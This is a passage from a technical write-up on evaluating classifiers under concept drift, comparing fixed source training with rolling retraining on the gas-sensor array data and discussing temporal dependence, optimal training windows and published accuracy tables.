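The 20 points lost at this step would be lost even if the sensors had never changed. The loss comes from a change in the mix of gases, combined with a rule that discards older data, so the score is a badly misleading measure of sensor drift. It is still a correct measure of the routine, since an operator who discarded everything before batch 5 would miss all the toluene in batch 6, although a real system might well keep its old examples.

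Gower-Winter and Krempl divide the range of possible inputs into regions to show when forgetting helps. Where recent examples contradict older ones, a learner should drop the older ones. Where nothing has changed, it can keep them, and where inputs appear for the first time, it only needs to learn from the new ones. Rolling retraining forgets in every region, including those where no recent example contradicts the old ones. The sensors had aged, so some of the toluene readings from batch 1 may have been out of date by batch 6, but the absence of toluene from batch 5 is not evidence that they were.

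A class can also be present but very rare in the training batch. Batch 4 has only 12 measurements of each of two gases that together make up 42% of batch 5. Batch 8 has only 18 measurements of toluene, which accounts for 101 of the 470 measurements in batch 9. There is no strict ceiling in these cases, but the classifier has little information about classes that make up a substantial share of its test batch.

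Some whole batches are small too. Batches 4, 5 and 8 have 161, 197 and 294 measurements, and they are the training data for the tests on batches 5, 6 and 9. Each measurement has 128 features, so batch 4 has only 33 more measurements than features. The fixed protocol always trains on the 445 measurements of batch 1. Rolling retraining trains on more than that at five of its nine steps, up to 3,613 for the test on batch 8, and on fewer at three. Differences between the rolling scores therefore partly reflect how much training data each classifier had.

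It is unclear how much harm the small batches do. According to the repository, within-batch accuracy is 100% for batch 4, 99.5% for batch 5 and 99.7% for batch 8, so even these few examples are enough to separate the gases when conditions don't change. But many different boundaries can separate a small sample perfectly, and some leave less room for drift than others, so small batches can make a classifier more fragile without lowering its within-batch accuracy. Suppose a tiny batch in the one-sensor example contains ethanol readings of 11 and 12 and ammonia readings of 21 and 22. The midpoint is then 16.5 instead of 15. This cutoff still classifies the whole month correctly, but the margin for ammonia shrinks from 3 units to 1.5. If the readings then fall by two units, accuracy is about 94%, compared with 100% for a cutoff of 15.

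Cutting every training batch to 161 examples would remove the differences in size and make the steps easier to compare, but it would discard more than 95% of batch 7 and would not restore the missing toluene examples.

### Neighbouring examples with the same label

The discussion so far assumes that the examples within a batch are independent draws. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) distinguishes drift, in which the distribution changes, from *temporal dependence*, in which knowing one observation helps predict another even though the distribution stays the same. Under temporal dependence, methods that learn almost nothing about the inputs can score highly.

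The best-known case is the Electricity dataset, a benchmark with 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales between 1996 and 1998. The task is to predict whether the price of electricity is up or down relative to its average over the previous 24 hours, and the correct answer is "down" 58% of the time. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) tests a *no-change predictor*, which ignores the inputs and repeats the previous label. If the labels were independent, this predictor would be right 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). Its actual accuracy is 85%, because "up" and "down" come in long runs.

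Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, then collected 18 published results for stream classifiers on these data. Only six were better than the no-change predictor, at 85.3%. They proposed a measure that takes this baseline into account, the *kappa-temporal statistic*:

κₜ = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

where p is the classifier's accuracy and p₀ is that of the no-change predictor. A perfect classifier has a value of 1, and one that merely equals the baseline has a value of 0. One of the best published accuracies, 88.5%, corresponds to 0.22. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives 81.23% for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, combined with a drift detector. This corresponds to −0.28.

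Kappa-temporal can be misleadingly high when one class is very common. In a dataset of ozone measurements, 97% of days are normal, and the no-change predictor is right about 95% of the time. A classifier that always predicts "normal" therefore has a kappa-temporal value of about 0.4, although it has learned nothing useful. For this reason, Žliobaitė and colleagues combine the statistic with Cohen's kappa, which compares a classifier with a random reshuffling of its own predictions and is 0 for one that always gives the same answer. Another approach is to use harder data, such as the benchmark introduced in *MAcPNN* (2026), where labels change so often that repeating the last one works badly.

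In another experiment, more directly relevant to rolling retraining, Žliobaitė and colleagues took a naive Bayes classifier that normally discards its old data when a detector signals drift, and replaced the detector with random alarms at least 30 examples apart. On the Electricity data, more frequent alarms led to higher accuracy. They then shuffled the inputs within each class but kept the order of the labels, which removes any change over time in p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within a class. More frequent alarms still raised accuracy. When they shuffled the examples completely, which also broke up the runs of equal labels, frequent alarms lowered accuracy.

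Rolling retraining restarts the classifier at every batch. Training on recent data can help even if each class produces the same inputs throughout, so a benefit from recent data does not by itself show that those inputs have changed. During a run of "up" labels, the class proportions are briefly very uneven, and a classifier trained on the last 30 examples learns that imbalance.

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, a study of image classifiers that learn continually from a stream. Researchers in that field often report *online accuracy*, the accuracy on the next few images before the classifier trains on them. One of the study's datasets has 460,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks in chronological order. A "blind" classifier that ignores the images and repeats the last label has an online accuracy of 50% on this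 dataset, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. A plausible reason is that contributors upload several pictures of the same place together.

Hammoud and colleagues also built a method to exploit this, called OverAdapt, which trains only the last layer of an image network and only on the newest images. Its online accuracy was 82%, but the final model's accuracy on held-out images from the whole stream was 5%. They then tested on images S places later in the stream, using the smallest S at which the blind classifier did no better than chance (256 for the landmarks). OverAdapt's accuracy fell by about 70 points, while networks trained on a random selection of all past images did about as well as before and overtook it.

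Real drift during the added delay is unlikely to explain much of the fall, because the test moved later by only 256 images, less than 0.06% of the stream. The comparison allowed only one training update for each group of incoming images, and the advantage of old images might be different with more training.

Hammoud and colleagues call the link between neighbouring labels spurious, but Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend adding previous labels to a classifier's inputs, because those labels are informative if they arrive in time. The two positions are compatible, since repeating the last label may be a good way to predict electricity prices even though its success shows nothing about how well a classifier adapts to changes in its inputs.

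### What remains with whole batches

The gas-sensor protocol trains on one whole batch and tests on the next, which removes most of this problem. Longer batches leave fewer test examples close to the training data. If every batch contained a single example, rolling retraining would be the no-change predictor, because a classifier that has seen only one label can only repeat it.

A rough calculation for the Electricity data shows how quickly the advantage disappears. Assume that each label depends only on the one before it, and ignore the daily cycle. The chance that two labels g half-hours apart agree is then about

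0.51 + 0.49 × 0.70ᵍ.

Neighbouring labels agree 85% of the time, but labels five hours apart agree only 52% of the time. If a batch lasts 1,000 half-hours, or about three weeks, repeating the last label of the previous batch throughout would add about 0.1 points to the 51% accuracy expected if labels were independent.

Similar class proportions in neighbouring batches can still help, however long the batches are. A simple way to check for this is to use a batch version of the blind classifier, which always predicts the most common class of the previous batch. On the gas data, its average accuracy over the nine steps, calculated from the documented class counts, is 19.3%, barely above the 16.7% from guessing among six gases. Always predicting the most common gas of batch 1 would give 20.7%. The class mix changes so erratically that the previous batch is no more useful for predicting the next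 one than the first batch is. The result could differ for data such as the politicians' tweets, where the balance between the parties reversed over five years. If the shift was gradual, each year's classifier would start with nearly the right proportions for the next year.

Neighbouring batches also resemble each other in their inputs. The protocol should capture much of this resemblance, since sensors in month 21 are only slightly older than in month 20, but some of it may be accidental. If a laboratory used the same contaminated bottle of ethylene in both months, a classifier could learn to recognise the contamination in batch 6 and benefit from it in batch 7. Its measured accuracy would then be higher than a user with clean gas would get. Neither the blind classifier nor the kappa-temporal statistic would reveal this, because both use only labels.

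One safeguard, described in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, is to leave an unused block between the training and test data, which makes the two more independent. For the gas data, this would mean training on batch t−2 and testing on batch t. But the gap also adds drift, so a lower score could come from either the greater independence or the added drift. If the concern is only about examples close to the boundary, a researcher can instead drop a short stretch at the start of each test batch. With batches of 10,000 landmark photographs, dropping the first 256 would remove less than 3% of the test data.

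## Why the two accuracies differ

For any target batch t, the two protocols test their classifiers on the same examples. Subtracting one accuracy from the other therefore cancels the difficulty of the batch, and what remains comes from the training data. Batch t−1 is newer than batch 1, but it also has a different number of examples and a different mix of classes. To separate age from the rest, imagine a third classifier, trained on a sample from the conditions of batch t−1 that matches batch 1 in size and class counts. If R*[t−1,t] is its accuracy on batch t, then

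R[t−1,t] − R[1,t] = (R*[t−1,t] − R[1,t]) + (R[t−1,t] − R*[t−1,t]).

The first bracket is the *freshness gain*, which comes from training on newer data of the same size and class mix. The second is the *sample effect*, which comes from the actual size and class mix of batch t−1 and can be negative. Suppose a classifier trained on batch 1 scores 60% on batch 8, and one trained on batch 7 scores 85%. If a classifier trained on a sample of batch 7 that matches batch 1 in size and class mix scores 80%, the freshness gain is 20 points and the sample effect is 5 points.

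In the gas data, batch 7 is large enough to supply a matched sample, and batch 6 is one ethylene measurement short. The other batches after the first have too few examples of at least one gas. Where a batch falls short, a researcher could instead cut both training batches down to the counts they share, but batches 2 to 5 have too little toluene for that to work. If a training batch is missing a class, the resulting limit on accuracy is entirely part of the sample effect.

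The split also depends somewhat on the order of the comparison. Matching batch 1 to batch t−1 instead would give a different freshness gain if extra examples help more when they are new. They probably do, since extra old examples only locate the old boundary more precisely.

### Two classes that move together

With unlimited training data and a constant class mix, the sample effect disappears and we can calculate the freshness gain exactly. Suppose each example has one input, x, and belongs to one of two equally common classes. In each class, x is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is m − 1.5 in class A and m + 1.5 in class B. The centre m is 0 in batch 1 and rises by 0.25 with each batch, so it reaches 2.25 in batch 10.

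The ideal threshold is m, halfway between the two means, and a classifier with unlimited data finds it. Its accuracy within the same batch is Φ(1.5), or 93.3%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the centre has since risen by m, the old threshold is too low. Class B is now further above it, so the classifier gets a share Φ(1.5 + m) of that class right, but only Φ(1.5 − m) of class A. Its accuracy is

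a(m) = ½ [Φ(1.5 + m) + Φ(1.5 − m)].

Fixed source training keeps the threshold at 0, so m grows with every batch. Rolling retraining resets the threshold each time, so it is always 0.25 too low.

| Target batch | Centre m | Fixed source training | Rolling retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 88.1% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 84.3% | 92.7% |
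| 6 | 1.25 | 79.8% | 92.7% |
| 7 | 1.50 | 74.9% | 92.7% |
| 8 | 1.75 | 70.0% | 92.7% |
| 9 | 2.00 | 65.4% | 92.7% |
| 10 | 2.25 | 61.3% | 92.7% |
| Mean | | 78.6% | 92.7% |

The averages differ by 14.1 points, although the learning method, the data and the speed of drift are the same in both columns.

The gap is large because the loss in accuracy grows faster than the threshold's offset. When the threshold is 0.25 too low, the classifier loses 3.9 points on class A but gains 2.7 on class B, so overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. For a small offset m, accuracy falls by about 0.097m², so doubling the offset roughly quadruples the loss. By batch 10 the fixed classifier's offset is nine times 0.25, and its overall accuracy has fallen by 32 points.

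Small batches can reverse the ranking. Suppose batch 1 is still unlimited, but every later batch has only four examples, two from each class, and the researcher puts the threshold halfway between the two class averages. With n examples, sampling error gives this threshold a variance of 1/n. Rolling accuracy on batch 3 then averages 90.5%, compared with 90.9% under fixed source training, because the sample effect of −2.2 points outweighs the freshness gain of 1.8 points. On batch 4, the fixed classifier's accuracy falls to 88.1%, and rolling retraining is more accurate.

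An uneven class mix in the training data can matter more. If nine in ten training examples belong to class B, the threshold that gives the highest training accuracy is lower by ln(9)/3, or 0.73, which is nearly as much as three batches of drift. On the next batch, with the classes equally common, that classifier scores 84.6%, compared with 92.7% for one trained on an even mix. If nine in ten belong to class A instead, the threshold moves up, in the same direction as the drift, and the classifier scores 91.1%.

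### Cycles, and drift that does not affect accuracy

Newer data are not always more relevant. Suppose m is 0 in odd batches and 1 in even ones. This is a limiting case of recurring change, but it is not gradual, because m jumps between 0 and 1 from each batch to the next. Rolling retraining always uses the wrong threshold for the next batch and scores 84.3% throughout. Fixed source training uses the wrong threshold for the five even batches but the ideal one for the four odd ones, so it averages 88.3%.

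With a slower cycle, rolling retraining scores higher, as it usually does. If m goes through 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5 before returning to 0, rolling retraining is always off by 0.5 and scores 90.9%, while fixed source training averages 90.0%. So when the fixed classifier has the higher average, the reason may be that old conditions came back rather than that the data were stable.

Some drift has no effect on either score. If each example has a second input unrelated to its class, and that input rises by 0.25 with each batch, all the points move parallel to the boundary. By batch 10 they have moved by more than two standard deviations, but both protocols still give 93.3% accuracy on every batch. So p(x) can change a lot while the two scores stay equal and steady.

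Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift*, call a change in p(x) alone *virtual drift* and a change in p(y|x) *real drift*. The effect of virtual drift depends partly on the type of classifier. They prove that, given suitable training, a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier can do well in both periods despite virtual drift, but a support vector machine may be unable to. A sufficiently flexible classifier can represent the whole of a curved boundary. A straight boundary may approximate the curve well in one region and badly in another, so the best straight line can change when the inputs move.

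Hinder and colleagues also point out that a fixed model's error can change while the best model stays the same, and the reverse. Both can happen in this example. If the two means move closer together, to −1 and 1, the ideal threshold is still 0, but accuracy falls to 84.1% with or without retraining. The freshness gain is zero, and the whole fall is due to harder data. If instead the centre rises to 1 and the means spread to 2.1 on either side of it, the old threshold still scores 93.2%, almost exactly its original accuracy, so the fixed classifier's accuracy alone would not reveal the shift. A new threshold would score 98.2%.

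### How far back to look

Neither protocol combines batches, although doing so can help. In the alternating example, a classifier trained on the last two batches would put its threshold at 0.5 and score 90.9% from batch 3 onwards, which is higher than either protocol's average. Combining batches also helps when they are small, but each additional batch adds older data.

Learning theorists have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) assumes that the inputs always come from the same distribution, but the rule that assigns the labels changes slightly after every example. Its algorithm ignores examples beyond a certain age and chooses the classifier that disagrees with the fewest remaining ones. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) lets the distribution of examples change instead,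 and also considers joint changes in inputs and labels, which is closer to the case of an ageing sensor.

Later results give a simple approximate bound. Suppose a learner trains on the last r batches and then classifies examples from the next one. Let

- n be the number of examples in each batch;
- d be the VC dimension of the set of classifiers it can choose from, which is the largest number of points that those classifiers can label in every possible way (1 for a cutoff on a single reading, k + 1 for a linear classifier with k features);
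- Δ be the most by which the accuracy of any classifier in the set can change from one batch to the next.

Leaving out constant factors, the learner's accuracy falls short of the best available classifier for the next batch by at most about

√(d/(rn)) + rΔ.

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the training set grows and is larger for richer sets of classifiers because they can fit more of the noise in the data. The second term is drift. A classifier's accuracy on a batch that is i steps old may differ from its current accuracy by up to iΔ, which averages to (r + 1)Δ/2 over the last r batches. This bound doubles to (r + 1)Δ, or roughly rΔ, because old data may make a bad classifier look better than it is and a good one look worse.

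To find the best window, set the derivative with respect to r to zero:

−½ √(d/n) r^(−3/2) + Δ = 0, so r* = (d / (4nΔ²))^(1/3).

At r*, the sampling term is twice the drift term, and their sum is 3(dΔ/(4n))^(1/3). For example, with d = 1, n = 100 and Δ = 0.01, r* is 2.9. The bound is then 8.8 points for three batches, 11 for one and 13.2 for ten.

*New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) derives a version of this result for a stream in which every example may come from a slightly different distribution (n = 1). The error is then proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3). Long had already achieved the same rate under a stricter measure of change. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long) proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. A longer record therefore does not remove the error, and halving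 the speed of drift reduces it by only about 21%.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina's main contribution was to measure Δ with the *discrepancy*, as defined above, which counts only changes that affect some classifier in the set. Earlier work used the distance between whole distributions, which counts every change in the data. In the example with the irrelevant second input, total variation, a standard distance between distributions, is about 0.10 per batch. If the learner considers only cutoffs on the first input, the discrepancy is zero. If it also considers diagonal boundaries, the discrepancy is positive, even though the best classifier never changes.

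The bound requires that the examples are independent and all labeled, that the learner finds the classifier that best fits its window, and that no single step exceeds Δ. The power cut before batch 10 of the gas data could easily have broken the last condition.

The square root in the sampling term also assumes that even the best classifier makes some errors. If some classifier in the set can represent the labeling rule perfectly, the sampling error shrinks faster, as d/(rn) up to logarithms. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies this case with a fixed input distribution and a changing rule. For one example per step, balancing d/r against rΔ gives a window of √(d/Δ) and an error of about √(dΔ). This agrees with Helmbold and Long's result that an algorithm can keep its error below ε if the rule changes by at most about ε²/(d ln(1/ε)) per example.

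### The two protocols as choices of window

Rolling retraining sets r to 1, so its bound is roughly √(d/n) + Δ. Fixed source training also uses a single batch, but that batch is t−1 steps old, so the drift term becomes (t−1)Δ. The bounds differ for the same two reasons as the accuracies. Batch 1 is older, which adds (t−2)Δ, and the sampling error differs if the batches are not the same size. The drift term is the worst case, in which every step goes in the same direction, so it is much too pessimistic when the distribution moves in a cycle.

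According to the formula, a window of one batch is enough only if Δ is at least half of √(d/n), meaning that the change per batch is large compared with the sampling error. The moving classes show the same pattern. With ten examples per batch and a rise of 0.25, training on one batch gives an average accuracy of 91.8%, and training on two gives 91.5%. With a rise of 0.05, one batch gives 92.3%, while the best window, four batches, gives 92.9%. Rolling retraining can therefore understate the accuracy an operator could achieve by keeping slightly older data, especially when drift is slow.

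The size of the batches matters too. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, analyse windows over batches of unequal size. They estimate an existing model's current error from recent test data rather than train a new model, but the trade-off is much the same, and the sampling term depends on the total number of examples in the window. In the gas data, a classifier for batch 5 that trains on batch 4 alone has 161 examples. Adding batch 3 gives it 1,747, which cuts the sampling term by about 70%. A classifier for batch 8 already has 3,613 examples from batch 7, so adding batch 6 cuts the term by only 22%. Older data are therefore much more likely to help for batch 5 than for batch 8, but rolling retraining excludes them in both cases.

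An operator rarely knows Δ in advance. Hanneke and colleagues avoid the need for it by using, roughly, the longest recent window on which some classifier still makes only a few mistakes. That works when labels are free of noise. For the general case, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, start with the latest example and keep doubling the window. At each stage they compare every classifier's estimated error on the last r examples with its estimated error on the last 2r, and they stop if any classifier's two estimates differ by more than sampling error would explain. The resulting bound is within a constant factor of the one for the best window, but the comparison can be hard to compute because it has to cover every classifier in the set.

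Recent work extends the theory without changing the basic trade-off. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces the explicit window with a method for removing noise from a signal. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers when some labels are wrong, and the algorithm's error again grows with the cube root of Δ.

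*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares training windows of 100 to 2,000 examples for a model that detects unusual data. After the data changed, the model with the largest window adapted more slowly than the one with the smallest, but it eventually performed better. Which window looks best therefore depends on how soon after the change the models are tested.

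These bounds show how errors scale, but they predict accuracy poorly. For the moving classes with a rise of 0.25, Δ is 4.9 points because a badly placed threshold can lose that much in one step, but a well-placed one loses only 0.6. The sampling term can be even further off. A linear classifier on the 128 gas features has d = 129, so the formula gives a sampling error of about 90 points for the 161 examples in batch 4, where the actual within-batch accuracy is 100%. This makes the formula unsuitable for choosing a window for the gas data. Hinder and colleagues likewise criticize guarantees of this kind for describing the worst case and being very loose on average.

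The worst case also assumes that the drift cannot be predicted. Mohri and Muñoz Medina mention that Freund and Mansour obtained better bounds for drift at a constant rate. In the moving-class example, a learner could extrapolate one step from the thresholds of the last two batches and reach the full 93.3%. Rolling retraining cannot do this because one batch contains no information about the direction of the drift.

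### Retraining under simulated shift

Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, compared training once with regular retraining. They took datasets with no time order, divided each into five clusters of similar inputs, and ordered the examples so that the stream cycled repeatedly through the clusters. The three classification datasets cover income in census records (Adult), wine quality, and breast tumour diagnosis.

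One version of each classifier was trained only on the first batch, which is fixed source training. Another was retrained after every batch on the most recent examples, up to 1,500 of them, on the assumption that labels arrive soon after each test. This is similar to rolling retraining, but the window is longer than a batch. Batches had 1,000 examples for Adult, about 650 for wine and 56 for breast cancer. The table gives average accuracies for three of the eleven classifiers.

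| Classifier | Dataset | Trained once | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adult | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Logistic regression | Wine | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Logistic regression | Breast cancer | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | Adult | 74.3% | 82.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | Wine | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | Breast cancer | 85.4% | 90.4% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | Adult | 70.0% | 77.2% |
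| Hoeffding adaptive tree | Wine | 33.4% | 47.2% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | Breast cancer | 35.3% | 85.6% |

Retraining raised the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy by 5 to 8 points but slightly lowered logistic regression's on two of the three datasets. The differences for logistic regression are small, and each comes from a single run, so they may be noise. Random forests gained 4.7 points on Adult and 4.8 on wine.

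When a dataset is rearranged by clusters of inputs, much of the advantage of a sliding window over fixed source training probably comes from having a larger and more varied sample, not more recent examples. The rearrangement changes p(x), and usually the class mix, but every example keeps its original label and the relation between inputs and classes stays the same, so old examples never become misleading. The first batch covers too little of the range of inputs because it comes from one cluster, while a sliding window contains more examples and often more than one cluster.

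The breast cancer dataset has only 569 examples, so the window of 1,500 never fills, and the retrained classifier accumulates every batch after the first. The Hoeffding adaptive tree's 50-point gain is therefore not evidence for discarding old data. This kind of tree adds a branch only when it has seen enough examples to justify one, and 56 were probably too few. An accuracy of 35.3% on a two-class task suggests that it mostly predicted whichever class was common in the first cluster.

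Retraining on the latest batch alone did not always help. In another version, Cabrera Martin and colleagues retrained only when a detector found a significant change in the error rate, and used only the current batch. On the wine data, this lowered the random forest's accuracy to 52.4%, compared with 55.0% when it trained once and 59.8% with the sliding window. The batches were the same length as the stretches from each cluster, so the next batch usually came from a different cluster, much as in the alternating example. But XGBoost improved from 53.7% to 58.3% under the same rule.

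Cabrera Martin and colleagues measured retraining by the total number of examples used in all updates, including repeats. On Adult, the sliding window retrained after every batch, using 14 updates and 20,500 examples to raise the random forest's accuracy from 79.4% to 84.1%. Most of this retraining was unnecessary, since the version with the error detector reached 83.9% with three updates and 3,000 examples. Their own method, which runs a separate detector for each cluster and also keeps the previous batch for training, reached 84.4% with four updates and 8,700 examples.

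On average across the three datasets, the sliding window raised the random forest's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.5%, using 12,493 examples in about 11 updates. Some of the other overall averages are less dependable. The published overall accuracy for XGBoost trained once is 67.7%, but its accuracies on the three datasets are 80.0%, 53.7% and 94.4%, which average 76.0%. The 10.5-point gain from retraining XGBoost, calculated from the overall figures, may therefore be much too high.

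## Gas-sensor results under both protocols

Zhang and Zhang (2015) published the fullest comparison of the two protocols on the gas data, with a table of accuracies for each. They ran some of the methods themselves and took results for others from the 2014 study by Liu and colleagues. Newer methods have since appeared, but the tables are still useful because they show the individual batch accuracies behind each average.

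### The methods and their averages

Five of the methods come from Liu and colleagues. Zhang and Zhang mention no labelled target examples for any of them.

- *SVM-rbf* is an ordinary support vector machine trained on the source batch. Its radial basis function (RBF) kernel judges how similar two readings are by the distance between them, which allows curved boundaries.
- *SVM-gfk* uses a geodesic flow kernel instead, which compares readings along a path of intermediate feature spaces between the source and target batches.
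- *SVM-comgfk* uses a combination of such kernels.
- *ML-rbf* adds manifold regularisation to the RBF kernel. This technique also learns from unlabelled readings, and penalises a classifier for treating neighbouring readings differently.
- *ML-comgfk* applies the same penalty with the combined kernel.

Zhang and Zhang's own methods build on the extreme learning machine (ELM), a neural network with one hidden layer whose input weights are random and never change. Training sets only the output weights β, in a single least-squares calculation. The baseline version, ELM-rbf, treats all its labelled examples alike. DAELM-S, the first of their two adaptations, weights source and target examples differently by minimising

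½‖β‖² + ½C_S × (squared errors on the source batch) + ½C_T × (squared errors on labelled target examples).

Zhang and Zhang set C_S to 0.01 and C_T to 10, so one labelled target example counts as much as 1,000 source examples. Their other method, DAELM-T, fits the labelled target examples directly and fits the rest of the target batch to the predictions of a base classifier trained on the source batch.

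| Method | Labelled target examples | Fixed source training | Rolling retraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM-rbf | none reported | 38.94% | 68.01% | +29.07 |
| SVM-gfk | none reported | 63.76% | 68.56% | +4.80 |
| SVM-comgfk | none reported | 64.00% | 69.40% | +5.40 |
| ML-rbf | none reported | 53.57% | 48.17% | −5.40 |
| ML-comgfk | none reported | 67.28% | 79.62% | +12.34 |
| ELM-rbf | some, number unclear | 57.93% | 63.36% | +5.43 |
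| DAELM-S | 20 | 80.84% | 84.53% | +3.69 |
| DAELM-S | 30 | 87.00% | 88.64% | +1.64 |
| DAELM-T | 40 | 85.62% | 85.10% | −0.52 |
| DAELM-T | 50 | 91.86% | 91.82% | −0.04 |

Two older methods each have results under only one protocol. CC-PCA, which estimates the direction of drift and removes it from the readings, averages 45.72% under fixed source training. The ensemble of Vergara and colleagues averages 80.04% in the rolling table, though it uses all the earlier batches.

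### How large the gap is

The ordinary support vector machine gains 29 points from rolling retraining, far more than any other method in the table. It is more accurate with rolling retraining on every batch from 3 to 9. The largest difference is on batch 8, where it scores 20.1% when trained on batch 1 and 91.8% when trained on batch 7.

Other simple methods have much smaller gaps on the same data. In *Balanced Distribution Adaptation for Metal Oxide Semiconductor Gas Sensor Array Drift Compensation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each reading the class of the most similar training examples. It averaged 56.7% under fixed source training and 65.2% under rolling retraining, a gap of 8.5 points. Tao and colleagues applied principal component analysis before a support vector machine, which averaged 68.6% under fixed source training and 69.1%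 under rolling retraining.

The 29 points therefore depend heavily on how this classifier handles unfamiliar readings, and they don't measure how far the sensors drifted. One possible explanation is that an RBF kernel gives a reading far from all the training examples a similarity near zero to every one of them, which leaves the classifier with almost no information for choosing a class, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier still uses the closest example, however far away it is.

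The next table gives the accuracies of the two plain classifiers by batch and the size of the training batch under rolling retraining. Under fixed source training, the training batch always has 445 samples.

| Target batch | SVM-rbf, fixed | SVM-rbf, rolling | Nearest neighbour, fixed | Nearest neighbour, rolling | Rolling training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 445 |
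| 3 | 61.0% | 87.8% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 1,244 |
| 4 | 50.9% | 90.1% | 60.2% | 83.2% | 1,586 |
| 5 | 18.3% | 56.3% | 64.5% | 55.8% | 161 |
| 6 | 28.3% | 42.5% | 71.9% | 61.8% | 197 |
| 7 | 28.8% | 83.5% | 52.0% | 78.9% | 2,300 |
| 8 | 20.1% | 91.8% | 32.0% | 88.1% | 3,613 |
| 9 | 34.3% | 63.0% | 46.0% | 34.7% | 294 |
| 10 | 34.5% | 22.6% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 470 |

Under rolling retraining, both classifiers do worst on batches 5, 6, 9 and 10. For batches 5, 6 and 9, the training data come from the small batches 4, 5 and 8. The nearest-neighbour classifier did better with the old training data on all four batches, and only on those. This pattern is consistent with a large negative sample effect, in which the small size or uneven gas mix of the latest batch outweighs the benefit of its being more recent. The table can't separate the effect of size from that of gas mix, because the small batches also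 contain few or no examples of some gases.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that methods trained on batch 1 do badly on batch 8 partly because batch 8 has only 294 measurements. Its small size could affect methods that use the target batch to adapt, but it doesn't explain the nearest-neighbour result. The classifier reaches 88.1% on the same measurements when trained on batch 7, so they are evidently not hard to classify.

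### Changes in rank

The two protocols lead to opposite conclusions about whether manifold regularisation with the RBF kernel (ML-rbf) helps. Under fixed source training, it averages 14.6 points more than the ordinary support vector machine and scores higher on seven of the nine batches. Under rolling retraining, it averages 19.8 points less and scores higher on only one.

The choice of kernel also matters, since manifold regularisation with the combined kernel beats the ordinary support vector machine under both protocols, while the RBF version beats it under only one. The published accuracies don't explain this difference. Unlabelled readings may help when the original classifier is very inaccurate, as it is on batches 5 to 8 under fixed source training. When the classifier is already mostly right, the manifold penalty could spread a wrong label across a group of neighbouring readings.

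Jiang and colleagues found a milder change among seven methods. Their comparison centres on joint distribution adaptation (JDA), which transforms the readings so that the source and target batches look alike, both overall and within each gas. Since the target batch has no labels, JDA uses the classifier's own predictions as provisional ones. Their own method, balanced distribution adaptation (BDA), adds an adjustable weight μ between the two aims:

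distance = (1 − μ) × (overall difference) + μ × (difference within each gas).

At μ = 0.5 the two aims count equally and BDA reduces to JDA. The version of JDA without a kernel ranks fifth under fixed source training, at 62.4%, and second under rolling retraining, at 79.4%. However, its nine published accuracies under rolling retraining average 79.2%, which ties it with two versions of BDA, so its exact rank there is uncertain, although it still rises. The RBF version of BDA comes first under both protocols, with 68.9% and 81.1%.

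Two methods from the same group also change rank between the protocols. In *Domain Correction Based on Kernel Transformation for Drift Compensation*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2018) used a kernel to map the source and target readings into a space where their averages lie close together. The method averaged 79.39% under fixed source training and 83.78% under rolling retraining. In 2019, Tao and colleagues trained a neural network to produce features that vary little between batches, measuring the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This method averaged 82.55% and 83.08%, which puts it ahead of the older one under fixed source training and slightly behind under rolling retraining. The 2019 paper cites the older method but leaves it out of both results tables, where the new method comes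 first.

Small differences between these methods deserve little weight, because some settings in all three papers were chosen by their accuracy on the target batch, which an operator without target labels could not measure. The 2018 paper lists the best penalty for each batch, with values from 0.001 to 10,000, and the 2019 paper lists the best number of examples per training step for each batch.

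Jiang and colleagues searched for the best μ separately for each target batch, which produced the 68.9% average for the RBF version under fixed source training. In a coarser test with one μ for all batches, the best average was 65.7%. This suggests that the separate tuning accounts for about 3 of the 4.5 points by which BDA leads JDA.

### When older training data do better

Rolling retraining is often less accurate than fixed source training on batch 6. The four papers together report batch 6 accuracy under both protocols for 18 methods that, as far as the papers indicate, had no labelled target examples. Fifteen of these methods were more accurate with batch 1 as the source than with batch 5. The 2018 kernel method, for example, reached 96.3% with batch 1 and 75.3% with batch 5. Much of the gap arises because batch 5 contains no toluene, which caps accuracy at 79.7% when it is the source.

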